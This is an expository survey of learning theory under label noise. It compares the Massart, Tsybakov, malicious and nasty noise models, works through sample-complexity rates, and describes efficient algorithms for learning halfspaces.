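# Massart, Tsybakov and Malicious Noise: What Can Be Learned from Unreliable Labels, and at What Computational Cost

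## Noise models and what each lets a supervisor get wrong

Computational learning theory studies how many examples and how much computing time an algorithm needs to find a rule that sorts inputs into two classes. The simplest setting assumes that every example is labeled correctly. Real labels come from people and instruments that make mistakes, and since 1985 theorists have defined several precise models of these errors. The models differ in who chooses which examples are corrupted and how much they may change them, so an overall error rate that is tolerable under one model can prevent learning under another.

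We call the source of the labels the supervisor and the algorithm that trains on them the student. Each label is +1 or −1. The target f is the true labelling rule. The student is given a class of rules that contains f, but not f itself.

### Learning from correct labels

Leslie Valiant set out the standard framework, now called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in 1984. Inputs x are drawn independently from a distribution D that the student does not know, each with its label f(x). The student is also given two numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a hypothesis h that disagrees with f with probability at most ε on an input drawn from D. In the distribution-free version, this guarantee must hold for every D. An efficient student runs in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*,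 gave the example of a customs officer who watches full searches of travellers and then has to pick out smugglers by sight. The customs service might accept a rule that is right 80% of the time (ε = 0.2) and want to be 98% sure of getting one (δ = 0.02).

The main class of rules in this literature is the halfspace, which labels a point by which side of a hyperplane it lies on: f(x) = sign(⟨w, x⟩ − θ), where w is a vector of d weights and θ is a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958 learned such rules, and Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, call learning an unknown halfspace arguably the most influential problem in the development of machine learning. With correct labels the problem is easy, since linear programming finds a good hyperplane in polynomial time for any distribution D.

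The number of examples needed to learn a class depends on its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Halfspaces in the plane can label three points in all eight ways if the points do not lie on one line, but they cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so V = 3. For halfspaces in d dimensions, V = d + 1.

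When all labels are correct, the student can look for a rule that fits every example. Suppose the class has N rules. A rule with error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits m of them with probability below e^(−εm). With m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples, the chance that any such rule fits them all is at most δ.

A single wrong label can make this procedure fail, because there may no longer be a rule that fits every example. Algorithms that draw firm conclusions from one example are the most vulnerable. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes a student who learns a conjunction ("x₁ and x₂ and not x₅") by starting with every possible condition and deleting each one that some positive example violates. If a negative example is labeled positive, the student deletes conditions that belong to the target and never restores them.

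The usual repair is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest labels in the sample. Angluin and Laird showed that finding this rule is intractable in general, so under noise a student may be unable to learn in reasonable time what it could learn with unlimited computation.

### Errors that follow a coin toss

Angluin and Laird introduced the mildest of the models, random classification noise. The supervisor receives a genuine input and reports the wrong label with probability η, which is the same for every input. Errors on different examples are independent. Angluin and Laird thought this suited settings where a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, noisy one classifies them. They required η < 1/2 because at one half the labels carry no information, and above one half they describe the complement of the target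 better than the target. The student must still approximate f rather than the noisy labels, but its running time is allowed to grow polynomially in 1/(1 − 2η) as η nears one half.

Real labellers are unlikely to have a constant error rate. As Diochnos (2026) observes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points near the boundary between two classes can look almost alike. An expert will get those wrong more often. Massart noise allows for this by giving each input x its own flip probability η(x), which the student does not know, with η(x) ≤ η < 1/2 for every x. The label gap, β = 1 − 2η, measures how far the least reliable label is from a coin flip.

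Vapnik had studied a model very similar to Massart noise by 1982. In 1988 Robert Sloan defined "malicious misclassification noise", which he and Ronald Rivest developed further in 1994. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, arrived at the condition from statistics. They wrote p(x) for the chance that the label of x is positive (their own symbol for it is η, which often causes confusion) and required |2p(x) − 1| ≥ h everywhere, so h is the label gap β. They also proved that ERM works under such noise with a moderate number of examples, and the model has been named after Massart since.

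In Sloan's version, an adversary takes control of the label with probability η and may report whatever it likes. If it then lies about x with probability q(x), the label is flipped with probability η·q(x), which never exceeds η, and a suitable q produces any η(x) up to that limit. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos therefore treat Sloan's model and Massart noise as the same. Diochnos keeps them apart because Sloan's adversary may let its choice depend on earlier examples, in which case the examples are no longer independent.

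Tsybakov noise drops the cap. Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov proposed the condition in 1999 for the related problem of discriminant analysis, and Tsybakov refined it in 2004. Flip probabilities may come arbitrarily close to one half, but only on a share of inputs that shrinks at a set rate. In the form that Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, use, there are constants A > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1 such that, for every t with 0 < t ≤ 1/2,

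Pr[η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t] ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α)).

With A = 2 and α = 1/2, the exponent is 1, so at most 2% of inputs may have a flip probability of 49% or more, and at most 0.2% may have one of 49.9% or more. With α = 3/4, the exponent is 3, and the limit at 49% or more falls to two in a million. With α = 1/4, the exponent is 1/3, and that limit rises to 43%. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) notes that the model gets harder as α decreases. At α = 0 with A ≥ 1, the condition excludes nothing.

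### Errors that an adversary places

In the three models so far, every input has a better than even chance of a correct label, leaving aside limiting cases of the Tsybakov condition. The remaining models give that up. An adversary controls a share ρ of the data and uses it to mislead the student. (Most authors write η for this share too. A separate letter keeps it apart from the flip probability.)

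Under adversarial label noise, also known as the agnostic model, the adversary leaves the inputs alone and chooses which of them to mislabel. In Blanc's (2026) definition, from *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, the adversary picks a labelling function, possibly randomised, that differs from the target on at most a share ρ of inputs, and the student sees independent examples labelled by that function. The adversary can concentrate all its errors in one region and get every label there wrong. David Haussler in 1992, and Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie in 1994, developed the model without assuming a true target. They asked the student only to do about as well as the best rule in the class.

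Malicious noise is the oldest of these models. Valiant proposed it in 1985, a year after PAC learning. For each example, with probability 1 − ρ, the student gets a genuine input with its correct label. Otherwise, an adversary supplies any input and any label. Kearns and Li gave the model its first thorough treatment, beginning in 1988, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target, the distribution and the current internal state of the student's algorithm, but not the outcomes of future coin tosses. They justified such a strong adversary by arguing that PAC learning assumes nothing about where inputs come from, so it would be odd to assume that errors are well behaved, when a hardware fault can corrupt data in any way. Against this adversary, a student who wants error ε can tolerate only a malicious noise rate somewhat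 below ε.

Under malicious noise, a coin toss decides which examples the adversary may corrupt. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) removed that restriction. Its adversary sees the entire clean sample, then chooses which examples to remove and replaces them with anything it likes, but the number of replacements must follow a binomial distribution with parameters m and ρ. The paper also includes a version in which the adversary may alter only labels. This version differs from adversarial label noise in timing, since the agnostic adversary commits to a plan before the sample is drawn. Blanc cites a recent proof that the two models are equivalent up to polynomial factors in sample size and running time.

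Researchers do not all use the word "noise" in the same way. Diochnos uses it only for models in which chance determines which examples may be corrupted, and so classifies nasty noise as a poisoning attack.

### Which model contains which

Random classification noise is Massart noise with constant η(x). Massart noise with cap η is a special case of malicious noise at rate ρ = η. When the malicious adversary controls an example, it can draw a fresh input from D and label it wrongly with probability η(x)/η, which gives the student the same distribution of examples as a Massart supervisor. Massart noise is also a special case of adversarial label noise, at a rate equal to the average of η(x), because a label adversary may flip labels at random. Nasty noise includes all the other models at the same rate, because its adversary may rewrite any example it chooses and can therefore imitate both the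 malicious adversary and the label adversary.

Any Massart supervisor satisfies the Tsybakov condition for any α, provided the constant A is at least (2/β)^(α/(1−α)). This is because no input has a flip probability of 1/2 − t or more when t is below β/2, and the right-hand side is at least 1 otherwise. Massart noise is therefore a special case of Tsybakov noise if A can depend on β, but the A required grows without limit as β shrinks, unless α = 0. If A and α are fixed in advance, neither model contains the other. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, give an example that fits both models. If a share ζ of inputs have flip probability η and the rest have none, the Tsybakov condition holds when ζ ≤ A·(1/2 − η)^(α/(1−α)). With A = 2 and α = 1/2, a supervisor who is reliable on 99% of inputs may flip labels on the other 1% with probability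 up to 49.5%.

Neither malicious noise nor adversarial label noise is a special case of the other. A malicious adversary can flood the sample with copies of one unusual input, which a label adversary cannot do because it cannot change which inputs the student sees. A label adversary, however, can ensure that the correct label never appears in some region. A malicious adversary cannot, because it controls only a randomly chosen subset of the examples, and the student still receives genuine examples from that region.

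A noise model that contains another is at least as hard to learn under, but containment doesn't show how much harder it is. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), Blanc, Huang and colleagues compared the two strongest adversaries, malicious and nasty noise, and found them essentially equivalent for efficient students that must work under every distribution. A student that reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate ρ can be converted into one that reaches error of roughly ε(1 − ρ) + ρ under nasty noise at the same rate.

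For a single known distribution, the answer reverses. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, the basic assumption of cryptography), then for any number r, some class of rules is efficiently learnable under malicious noise at a certain rate, while nasty noise at 1/r of that rate keeps every efficient student below 51% accuracy. Part of the reason is that when the same input appears with both labels, the student can infer that a malicious adversary supplied at least one of the two, and so learns something about what the adversary is doing. The gap is much smaller for students that ignore such contradictory pairs. Any efficient student of this kind that withstands malicious noise at rate ρ can be converted into one that withstands nasty noise at rate cρ, for any constant c below 1/2.

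### Four supervisors who are right 55% of the time

Four imaginary supervisors make the differences concrete. By the crude measure of overall accuracy they are equals.

| Supervisor | What goes wrong | Narrowest model that fits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Errs with probability 45% on every input | Random classification noise | η = 0.45, β = 0.10 |
| B | Errs with probability 41% on half the inputs and 49% on the other half | Massart noise | η = 0.49, β = 0.02 |
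| C | Is always wrong on a chosen 45% of inputs and always right elsewhere | Adversarial label noise | ρ = 0.45 |
| D | An adversary replaces 45% of the examples | Malicious noise, or nasty noise if the adversary picks which ones | ρ = 0.45 |

Supervisors A and B are both above chance on every input. If a student could get repeated, independent answers about the same input, a majority vote would eventually give the correct label. For the vote to be right 95% of the time, the student would need about 270 answers from A, and about 6,800 from B on its harder half of the inputs. Students in these models cannot ask again, and under a continuous distribution no input appears twice, so they have to combine evidence from different inputs using what they know about the class of rules. The comparison still shows why B's cap of 49% matters more than its average of 45%. Both supervisors also satisfy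 the Tsybakov condition. With α = 1/2, the constant must be at least 20 for A and 50 for B.

Supervisor C is more accurate than chance only on average. Asking C to label the same input again does not help, because C gives the same wrong answer every time, like a labeller with a settled misconception. C's noise satisfies neither a Massart cap nor any Tsybakov condition with α above zero, because the share of inputs with a flip probability of at least 1/2 − t stays at 45% however small t becomes.

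D's noise can't be described by a flip probability for each input. 55% of its examples are genuine, and the rest may carry wrong labels, or correct labels on inputs unrepresentative enough to mislead. D's accuracy is therefore at least 55%. D at 45% cannot reproduce B at 45%, even though malicious noise looks far worse than anything B does. For every input, D passes on at least 55% of the genuine, correctly labelled examples, whereas B labels only 51% correctly on its harder half. An adversary would need a rate of 49% to imitate B.

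### Label error and target error

The label error of a hypothesis h is the probability that h disagrees with the supervisor's label on a fresh example, and the student can estimate it from the data. The target error of h is the probability that h disagrees with f. Only the target error measures whether the student has learned the truth, but the student cannot estimate it from the data. If the supervisor has flip probabilities η(x), the label error of f itself is the average of η(x) over D, written OPT. OPT is 0.45 for A, B and C.

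A short calculation links the two scores. Fix an input x. If h agrees with f there, h disagrees with the supervisor's label exactly when the supervisor errs, which has probability η(x). If h disagrees with f there, h disagrees with the label exactly when the supervisor is right, which has probability 1 − η(x). Moving from the first case to the second adds 1 − 2η(x). Averaging over x gives

label error of h − OPT = average over x of (1 − 2η(x))·[h(x) ≠ f(x)],

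where the bracket is 1 if h and f disagree at x and 0 otherwise. Massart and Nédélec use the identity in this general form. Under random classification noise the weight 1 − 2η(x) is constant, and the identity reduces to the formula of Angluin and Laird: label error = η + (1 − 2η) × target error. Ranking hypotheses by label error then ranks them by target error as well, which is why ERM is a sound principle for supervisor A.

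Under Massart noise the weights vary, but each lies between β and 1, so the excess label error (the left-hand side) is at least β times the target error and at most equal to it. A hypothesis with an excess of one percentage point has a target error of exactly 10% under supervisor A, but it can have a target error as high as 50% under B. B's weights are 0.18 on the easier half and 0.02 on the harder half, so a hypothesis that is wrong on the entire harder half has a label error of 0.46, only 0.01 above the target's 0.45. One that is wrong on the entire easier half has a label error of 0.54, an excess nine times as large, although both hypotheses have a target error of 50%.

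A Tsybakov supervisor's weights can be arbitrarily close to zero, but a similar bound still holds. Suppose h disagrees with f on a share p of inputs, and let t satisfy A·t^(α/(1−α)) = p/2. Inputs with a flip probability of 1/2 − t or more make up at most half of the disagreement, and the remaining inputs in the disagreement each have a weight above 2t. The excess label error is therefore at least p·t, which is proportional to p^(1/α). To reduce the target error to 0.1, the student must reduce the excess label error to the order of 0.01 if α = 1/2, and to the order of 0.0001 if α = 1/4.

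For supervisor C, the weights are +1 where C is right and −1 where C is wrong. A hypothesis that copies C's mistakes has a target error of 0.45 but a label error of zero, while the target itself has a label error of 0.45. If the class contains such a hypothesis, ERM will choose it over the target. It therefore matters whether a paper reports target error or label error. Blanc points out that work on adversarial label noise uses both, and that the best achievable figure depends on the choice. A hypothesis with label error e has a target error of at most e + ρ, and this bound cannot be improved in general. The mean weight does not reveal these problems, since it is 0.10 for A, B and C.

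Under malicious or nasty noise, the adversary alters which inputs appear as well as their labels, so disagreement with the training data is no longer a weighted count of disagreements with f under D. Work on these models therefore measures target error on clean inputs from D, a quantity that the student never observes directly.

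## How many noisy labels suffice when computation is unlimited

A learner with unlimited computing time can run ERM by checking every rule in the class against the sample. Nobody knows how to do this in polynomial time for halfspaces under Massart noise, but the procedure shows how much information the labels contain.

Under Massart noise, a rule that disagrees with f on a share p of inputs has label error at least βp higher than f's, so f has the lowest label error of any rule, inside the class or outside it. With unlimited examples, ERM would therefore recover f. With limited examples, it may return a rule whose label error exceeds OPT by some amount s, and the number of examples determines how small s is.

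### Why comparing rules is cheaper than scoring them

Suppose the student scores each rule separately. Over n examples, the observed share of disagreements typically differs from its true value by order 1/√n, and for a class of VC dimension V the largest difference across all the rules is of order √(V/n). The student therefore needs about V/s² examples to rule out every rule with an excess of s or more. At this rate, called the slow rate, halving s requires four times as many examples. With correct labels, the student needs only about V/s.

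ERM can do better than the slow rate because it only has to rank rules. Suppose a rule h has excess label error s. For each example, let Z be 1 if h disagrees with the label and f does not, −1 if f disagrees with it and h does not, and 0 otherwise. The average of Z over the sample is h's observed error rate minus f's, and its expected value is s.

1. Where h and f agree, Z is zero whatever the supervisor reports. Errors on those inputs count equally against both rules and cancel.
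2. Z is therefore nonzero only on the share p of inputs where the rules disagree, and its variance is at most p.
3. Since disagreement on a share p costs at least βp in label error, p is at most s/β. The variance of Z is then at most s/β as well.
4. The average of Z over n examples has a standard deviation of at most √(s/(βn)). ERM can prefer h to f only if this average falls from its expected value s to zero or below, which is unlikely once n is well above 1/(βs).

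As h approaches f, the gap that the student must detect shrinks, but so does the randomness in the comparison. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance to bound the chance of a large deviation, implies that step 4 goes wrong with probability at most e^(−0.3βsn). For a class of N rules, n = ln(N/δ)/(0.3βs) examples are then enough to eliminate every rule with an excess above s, with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from the factor 0.3β, this is the formula for correct labels. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) give the same argument for finite classes in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*.

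Halfspaces form an infinite class, so adding up the failure probabilities rule by rule does not work. Massart and Nédélec instead controlled all the rules at once, using a concentration inequality due to Michel Talagrand and allowing larger deviations for rules with a larger excess. They proved that the expected excess label error of ERM is at most a constant times

- (V/(βn))·(1 + ln(β²n/V)) if β > √(V/n),
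- √(V/n) otherwise.

They also proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee an excess error below a constant times the smaller of V/(βn) and √(V/n). The logarithm in the upper bound can be removed for some classes, but not for halfspaces in two or more dimensions.

The condition β > √(V/n) means that the cap helps only if the student has more than V/β² examples. With fewer, the least reliable labels are too close to coin flips for the student to gain from knowing the cap.

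Before this result, Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi had bounded the excess by roughly √(OPT·V/n), which improves on the slow rate only when noise is rare. Massart and Nédélec compared the two bounds for a supervisor who errs on every input with probability 25%. In that case OPT = 1/4 and β = 1/2, and the newer bound is on the order of the older one squared. If the student knows nothing about the noise except OPT, the older bound is close to the best possible, because the supervisor may flip labels with probability very near one half on some inputs. The fast rate thus depends on labels that are clearly better than chance on every input, not just on average.

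### One factor of β or two

Later papers differ on whether this bound scales with 1/β or 1/β². Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, quote a sample size proportional to 1/(βγ²ε) for a label error of OPT + ε. Here γ is the margin, the smallest distance from any example to the separating hyperplane, and 1/γ² replaces V. Nasser and Tiegel quote V·log(1/ε)/(β²ε) for the same error.

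The original theorem concerns label error and has a single β. Setting V/(βn) = s gives n ≈ V/(βs). A second factor of β appears when the student wants a target error of ε. Each point of target error may add only β points of label error, so the student must reduce s to βε, which requires n ≈ V/(β²ε). For label error, the version with β² is a valid upper bound but is too large by a factor of about 1/β. Nasser and Tiegel state it for caps bounded away from one half, where that factor is only a constant.

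The factor of 1/β² is necessary for target error. In the hard cases from Massart and Nédélec's lower bound, the candidate targets differ only on inputs with a flip probability of exactly η, so the excess label error is exactly β times the target error. The number of repeated answers needed for a majority vote also scales as 1/β². In effect, the student needs about 1/β² noisy labels for every correct label it would otherwise have used.

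The table gives sample sizes for V = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Goal | Correct labels | Cap η = 0.45 | Cap η = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label error within 5 points of OPT | 2,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Target error of 5% | 2,000 | 200,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Target error of 5%, at the slow rate | 40,000 | 4,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Moving the cap from 0.45 to 0.49 divides β by five and multiplies the number of labels needed for a 5% target error by 25. The variance argument reduces the number of labels by a factor of 1/ε = 20 in every column. The figure of 40,000 in the first row comes from the slow rate, because the allowed excess of 0.05 is larger than β = 0.02, which makes V/s² the smaller of the two bounds. Achieving that excess may be worthless, because if every label is wrong with probability 49%, a rule that misclassifies every input has a label error only two percentage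 points above OPT and so meets it.

### Between the slow rate and the fast rate

The Massart bound depends on the cap even if very few inputs come near it. The Tsybakov condition takes account of how common the unreliable labels are, and the variance argument carries over with one change. Under this condition, disagreement on a share p of inputs costs at least something proportional to p^(1/α) in label error. A rule with excess s can therefore disagree with f on a share of order s^α at most, and the variance of Z is also of that order. For a class of VC dimension V, the comparison is reliable once s exceeds about √(s^α·V/n), which gives

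n ≈ A·V/s^(2−α),

up to a logarithmic factor and with the constant A included. Nasser and Tiegel quote this bound for halfspaces from work by Steve Hanneke. The general theorem of Massart and Nédélec has the same exponent.

The bound is the slow rate V/s² at α = 0 and approaches V/s, the rate for correct labels, as α approaches 1. With V = 100, A = 1 and s = 0.05, the student needs about 40,000 examples at α = 0, 19,000 at α = 1/4, 9,000 at α = 1/2 and 4,200 at α = 3/4.

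The sample size needed for a given target error is far more sensitive to α. A target error of ε requires an s of order ε^(1/α), so the sample size becomes V/ε^(2/α − 1). For a target error of 5%, that is about 15,000 examples at α = 3/4, 800,000 at α = 1/2 and 128 billion at α = 1/4. The 15,000 is well below the 200,000 needed for a Massart cap of 0.45, even though the Tsybakov supervisor has no cap. With A = 1 and α = 3/4, at most 0.0125% of inputs may have a flip probability of 45% or more, whereas a Massart supervisor with that cap may have a flip probability of 45% on every input.

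The number of examples needed does grow steeply at small α. A Tsybakov supervisor can place its least reliable labels on a share ε of inputs, where the label gap is of order ε^((1−α)/α). Learning the target on that region requires about (V/ε)/gap² examples, which gives the same exponent, 2/α − 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a lower bound of order d/ε^(1/α) for halfspaces in d dimensions. This bound is weaker, but it still shows that the number of examples must grow exponentially in 1/α.

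### Learning from several sources at once

So far, all examples have come from one distribution. Now suppose there are k sources, such as hospitals with different patients, and the same target f is correct for all of them. The student can choose how many examples to draw from each source and must produce, for each source, a rule whose label error is within s of a benchmark.

With correct labels, this takes about (V + k)/s examples in total, and in the agnostic setting about (V + k)/s². In both cases an extra source adds a cost that does not depend on V. One might expect bounded noise to give (V + k)/s as well. Hanashiro and colleagues proved that it does not. Even if every label from every source is wrong with a known probability of 25%, the student needs on the order of

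V/s + k·min(1/s², V/s)

examples, and their algorithm achieves this up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm pools the sources and runs ERM on the mixture. The resulting rule is good on average, so it is good on at least half of the sources, but the student does not know which half. The algorithm therefore tests the rule on each source, sets aside the sources where it passes, and repeats the process with the rest. The tests require many examples. To find out whether a rule's label error is 25% or 25% + s, the student has to score the rule without using the errors of f to cancel the noise, which takes about 1/s² examples per source. The alternative is to learn a good stand-in for f on that source and compare the rule with it, which takes V/s examples. Hanashiro and colleagues showed that no third method needs fewer examples, and that any student who solves the learning problem can also solve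 the testing problem with few extra examples.

For V = 100, 50 sources and s = 0.05, the hoped-for rate would give 3,000 examples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. About 22,000 are actually needed, compared with 60,000 in the agnostic setting and 100,000 for learning each source separately. Bounded noise still has some advantage because learning the shared rule still takes V/s examples, but each extra source has to be checked at the slow rate.

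Massart noise also requires more labels here than random classification noise, although the two require similar numbers for a single source. Hanashiro and colleagues proved a further lower bound of order k√V/s, for caps of up to 0.49, when the student must come within s of each source's own unknown OPT. Their construction varies the flip probabilities so that two situations produce the same overall share of positive labels. The student can tell them apart only by seeing some input more than once, and among V equally likely inputs a repeat takes about √V draws. This term is the larger one when V exceeds 1/s². It is not known whether the number of labels needed is higher still, perhaps as high as kV/s.

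### Learning a target that drifts

Bounded noise keeps more of its advantage when the target changes over time. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a student who receives one example per step from a distribution that may drift. The probability of any event can change by at most the drift rate Δ from one step to the next. Old examples become misleading, so the student applies ERM only to a window of the last W examples.

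A longer window reduces the sampling error but includes more outdated examples, which add an error of order ΔW. Under Massart noise, the sampling error is about V/(βW). The two errors are equal at W ≈ √(V/(βΔ)), which gives an excess label error of about √(VΔ/β). The variance argument still works within the window because the old targets differ little from the current one. The drift only adds a term of order ΔW/β to the bound on how often a rule with a small excess can disagree with the current target. Under adversarial label noise, the sampling error is √(V/W), and the best achievable excess is of order (VΔ)^(1/3).

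Ma and colleagues proved the Massart rate up to logarithmic factors. They also showed that no student can improve on it for halfspaces, even under random classification noise, as long as β³ > VΔ. With V = 100 and Δ = 10⁻⁶, the excess is about 1 percentage point for correct labels, 3.2 points for a Massart cap of 0.45 and 4.6 points for adversarial label noise. At a cap of 0.49, the Massart formula gives 7.1 points, which is worse than the adversarial rate, so the cap no longer helps. Even at 0.45, the guarantee on target error is weak, since a rule with an excess of 3.2 points can be wrong on up to 32% of inputs.

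These rates assume unlimited computation. For halfspaces with margin γ, the polynomial-time algorithm of Ma and colleagues reaches a label error of about η + Δ^(1/3)/γ. Its benchmark is the cap η, which may be far above OPT, and its error grows with the cube root of Δ, as it does under adversarial label noise. Ma and colleagues also proved that a broad class of efficient methods, which compute low-degree polynomials of the data, cannot avoid the cube root even when every label has the same chance of being wrong.

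## Efficient learning of halfspaces under Massart noise

For thirty years, nobody had an efficient substitute for ERM on halfspaces under Massart noise. Sloan asked for one in 1988 for disjunctions (rules such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₅", a simple kind of halfspace), and Edith Cohen asked for one for all halfspaces in 1997. In a 2003 tutorial, Avrim Blum highlighted the problem of finding a hypothesis with a label error of 49%, just below the 50% of random guessing, when the labels come from an unknown disjunction with a noise cap of 1%. As late as 2018, nobody knew an efficient distribution-free algorithm even for this task.

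In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches a label error of η + ε for any halfspace and any distribution of inputs. On Blum's problem, its error is close to 1%.

Efficient algorithms for random classification noise had existed since the 1990s. When every label has the same flip probability η, the expected label at x is (1 − 2η)·f(x), so the noise shrinks every average of the labels by the same factor, and the student can correct for it. Under Massart noise the factor, 1 − 2η(x), is unknown and differs between inputs. A Massart supervisor with cap η is at least as reliable on every input as a random one with rate η, but the extra reliability can make these algorithms fail. *Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) attributes the failure to tuning the algorithms too closely to a single noise rate.

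### A loss weighted by distance

Adding a constant coordinate to every input makes the target hyperplane pass through the origin, so every halfspace can be written as sign(⟨w, x⟩) for some vector w. Scale the inputs to length at most 1 and let w have length 1. Then |⟨w, x⟩| is the distance from x to the hyperplane. Suppose for now that the target, w*, has margin γ, meaning that |⟨w*, x⟩| ≥ γ for every input.

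The label error jumps as w turns, which leaves gradient descent with no slope to follow. The usual remedy is to minimise a convex function that stands in for the error. The 2019 algorithm uses the LeakyReLU loss, with a parameter λ set slightly above η. On an example (x, y), the loss is

- (1 − λ)·|⟨w, x⟩| if w disagrees with the label y,
- −λ·|⟨w, x⟩| if w agrees with it.

A disagreement therefore costs more than an agreement earns, and both amounts grow with distance. Let err(w, x) be the probability that w disagrees with a fresh label at x. The expected loss at x is

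err(w, x)·(1 − λ)·|⟨w, x⟩| − (1 − err(w, x))·λ·|⟨w, x⟩| = (err(w, x) − λ)·|⟨w, x⟩|.

Without the distance factor, the average loss L(w) would be the label error minus λ. This factor makes the loss convex, but it also gives little weight to inputs near the hyperplane.

A small example in the plane shows that minimizing the loss can give an error far above OPT. Suppose 70% of examples are at (1, 0) and are always correctly labeled +1. The other 30% are at (−0.1, 0.1), where the correct label is also +1 but 10% of the labels are wrong. OPT is 3%, and a halfspace with a margin of 0.09 classifies both points correctly. With λ = 0.1, however, the loss is lowest at w ≈ (0.89, 0.46), which puts the second point on the wrong side at a distance of 0.04, so the label error is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%.

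Other convex losses have the same weakness. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that for any decreasing convex loss, there is a distribution with margin γ on which the minimiser misclassifies at least a fraction min(η/(8γ), 1/2) of inputs. With a noise cap of η = 1%, this bound reaches 50% at a margin of 0.0025. But under random classification noise with a margin, a suitable convex loss finds a good halfspace.

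### The confident region

In the example, w misclassifies the near point but correctly classifies the far one, at a distance of 0.89. The 2019 algorithm relies on a general version of this fact: any w with negative average loss has low label error on inputs far enough from its hyperplane. The argument has four steps.

1. The target has a negative loss. At every input, err(w*, x) = η(x) ≤ η < λ, so every input contributes a negative amount. Since each distance is at least γ, L(w*) ≤ −γ(λ − OPT). With λ = η + ε, this is at most −γε.
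2. Because L is convex, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts w slightly after each example, finds a w with L(w) ≤ −γε/2 in about 1/(γ²ε²) steps.
3. For a threshold T between 0 and 1, let R_T be the set of inputs at distance T or more from the hyperplane of w. An input at distance 0.3 belongs to R_T for 30% of thresholds. L(w) is therefore the average, over all thresholds, of the total of err(w, x) − λ on R_T.
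4. If that average is negative, the total must be negative for at least one T. On that R_T, the label error of w is below λ.

A more careful version of step 4 shows that some such region contains at least a fraction |L(w)|/(2λ) of the inputs, which is at least of order γε.

The student finds a good T by trying thresholds on a sample. It labels every input in R_T according to w, sets those inputs aside, and starts again on the rest with a new w. Each round labels a fraction of order γε of the remaining inputs, so after about log(1/ε)/(γε) rounds less than an ε fraction of all inputs remains, and the student can label those arbitrarily. The output is a decision list of pairs (w, T), and the first pair whose region contains x determines its label. In the example, the first round labels the far point, leaving only the near point for the second round. Gradient descent therefore turns w towards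 the near point, and the final label error is 3%.

The repetition works because the cap on the noise rate holds for every input. Only step 1 uses the noise assumption, and it is valid for any subset of inputs, so the target still has a label error of at most η on the inputs that remain after earlier rounds. Supervisor C from the first section doesn't guarantee this, since the inputs left after a few rounds could be exactly those that C always gets wrong. Because Massart noise is capped on every input, weak learners for other classes can also be boosted to an error of η + ε.

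Chen and colleagues suggest crowdsourcing as a setting where the assumption might hold. An agency assigns items to workers at random, and a share η of the workers are dishonest or prejudiced. These workers may lie about any of their items, but they cannot choose which items they receive, so they can corrupt at most a share η of the labels on any kind of item. Chen and colleagues also show that the 2019 algorithm and their own still work if the lies depend on earlier examples, which is the case where Sloan's model differs from Massart noise, according to Diochnos.

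### Why the error stops at the cap

Step 4 compares the label error of w with λ, not with the target's error. Once the student finds a region where w has label error below λ, it accepts w there, even if the target makes no errors in that region. Setting λ below η would not help, because the target could then have a positive loss on the noisier inputs and step 1 would fail.

The algorithm can lose accuracy in this way even when every label is correct. Suppose 95% of examples are at (0.6, −0.284) and 5% are at (−0.6, 0.6), all correctly labelled +1. A halfspace with a margin of 0.13 classifies both points correctly, so OPT is zero. If the algorithm is set to allow for 10% noise, with λ = 0.1, its loss is lowest at w = (1, 0), which misclassifies the second point. Both points are 0.6 away from the hyperplane, so no distance threshold separates the correct predictions from the wrong ones. The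 label error is 5%, which is below λ, so the algorithm stops.

Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that a different convex loss would not remove this problem. For every decreasing convex loss, there is a distribution on which the error beyond every threshold remains proportional to η. If OPT is below η by an amount ξ, their algorithm achieves an error below η by an amount of order γ²ξ². For γ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.05, the improvement is about 0.0025 percentage points, ignoring constants.

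They thought it plausible that no efficient algorithm could do much better, and later work has given strong evidence for this. The obstacle depends on allowing every distribution of inputs. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) cites a polynomial-time learner that avoids this obstacle for Gaussian inputs and hyperplanes through the origin.

The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the cap. A label error of η + ε implies a target error of at most 2η + ε, so with a cap of 1% the student gets at least 98% of inputs right, less ε. With a cap near one half, the guarantee barely limits the target error. Supervisor B has a cap of 49% and an OPT of 45%. A hypothesis that is wrong on all of B's harder half and a third of the easier half has a label error of exactly 49%, so it satisfies the guarantee. Its target error is 67%, which is worse than random guessing.

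### A hypothesis that is itself a halfspace

The decision list may contain many halfspaces, each used in its own region. Chen and colleagues gave the first efficient proper learner for this problem, meaning one that outputs a single halfspace. It achieves the same error of η + ε.

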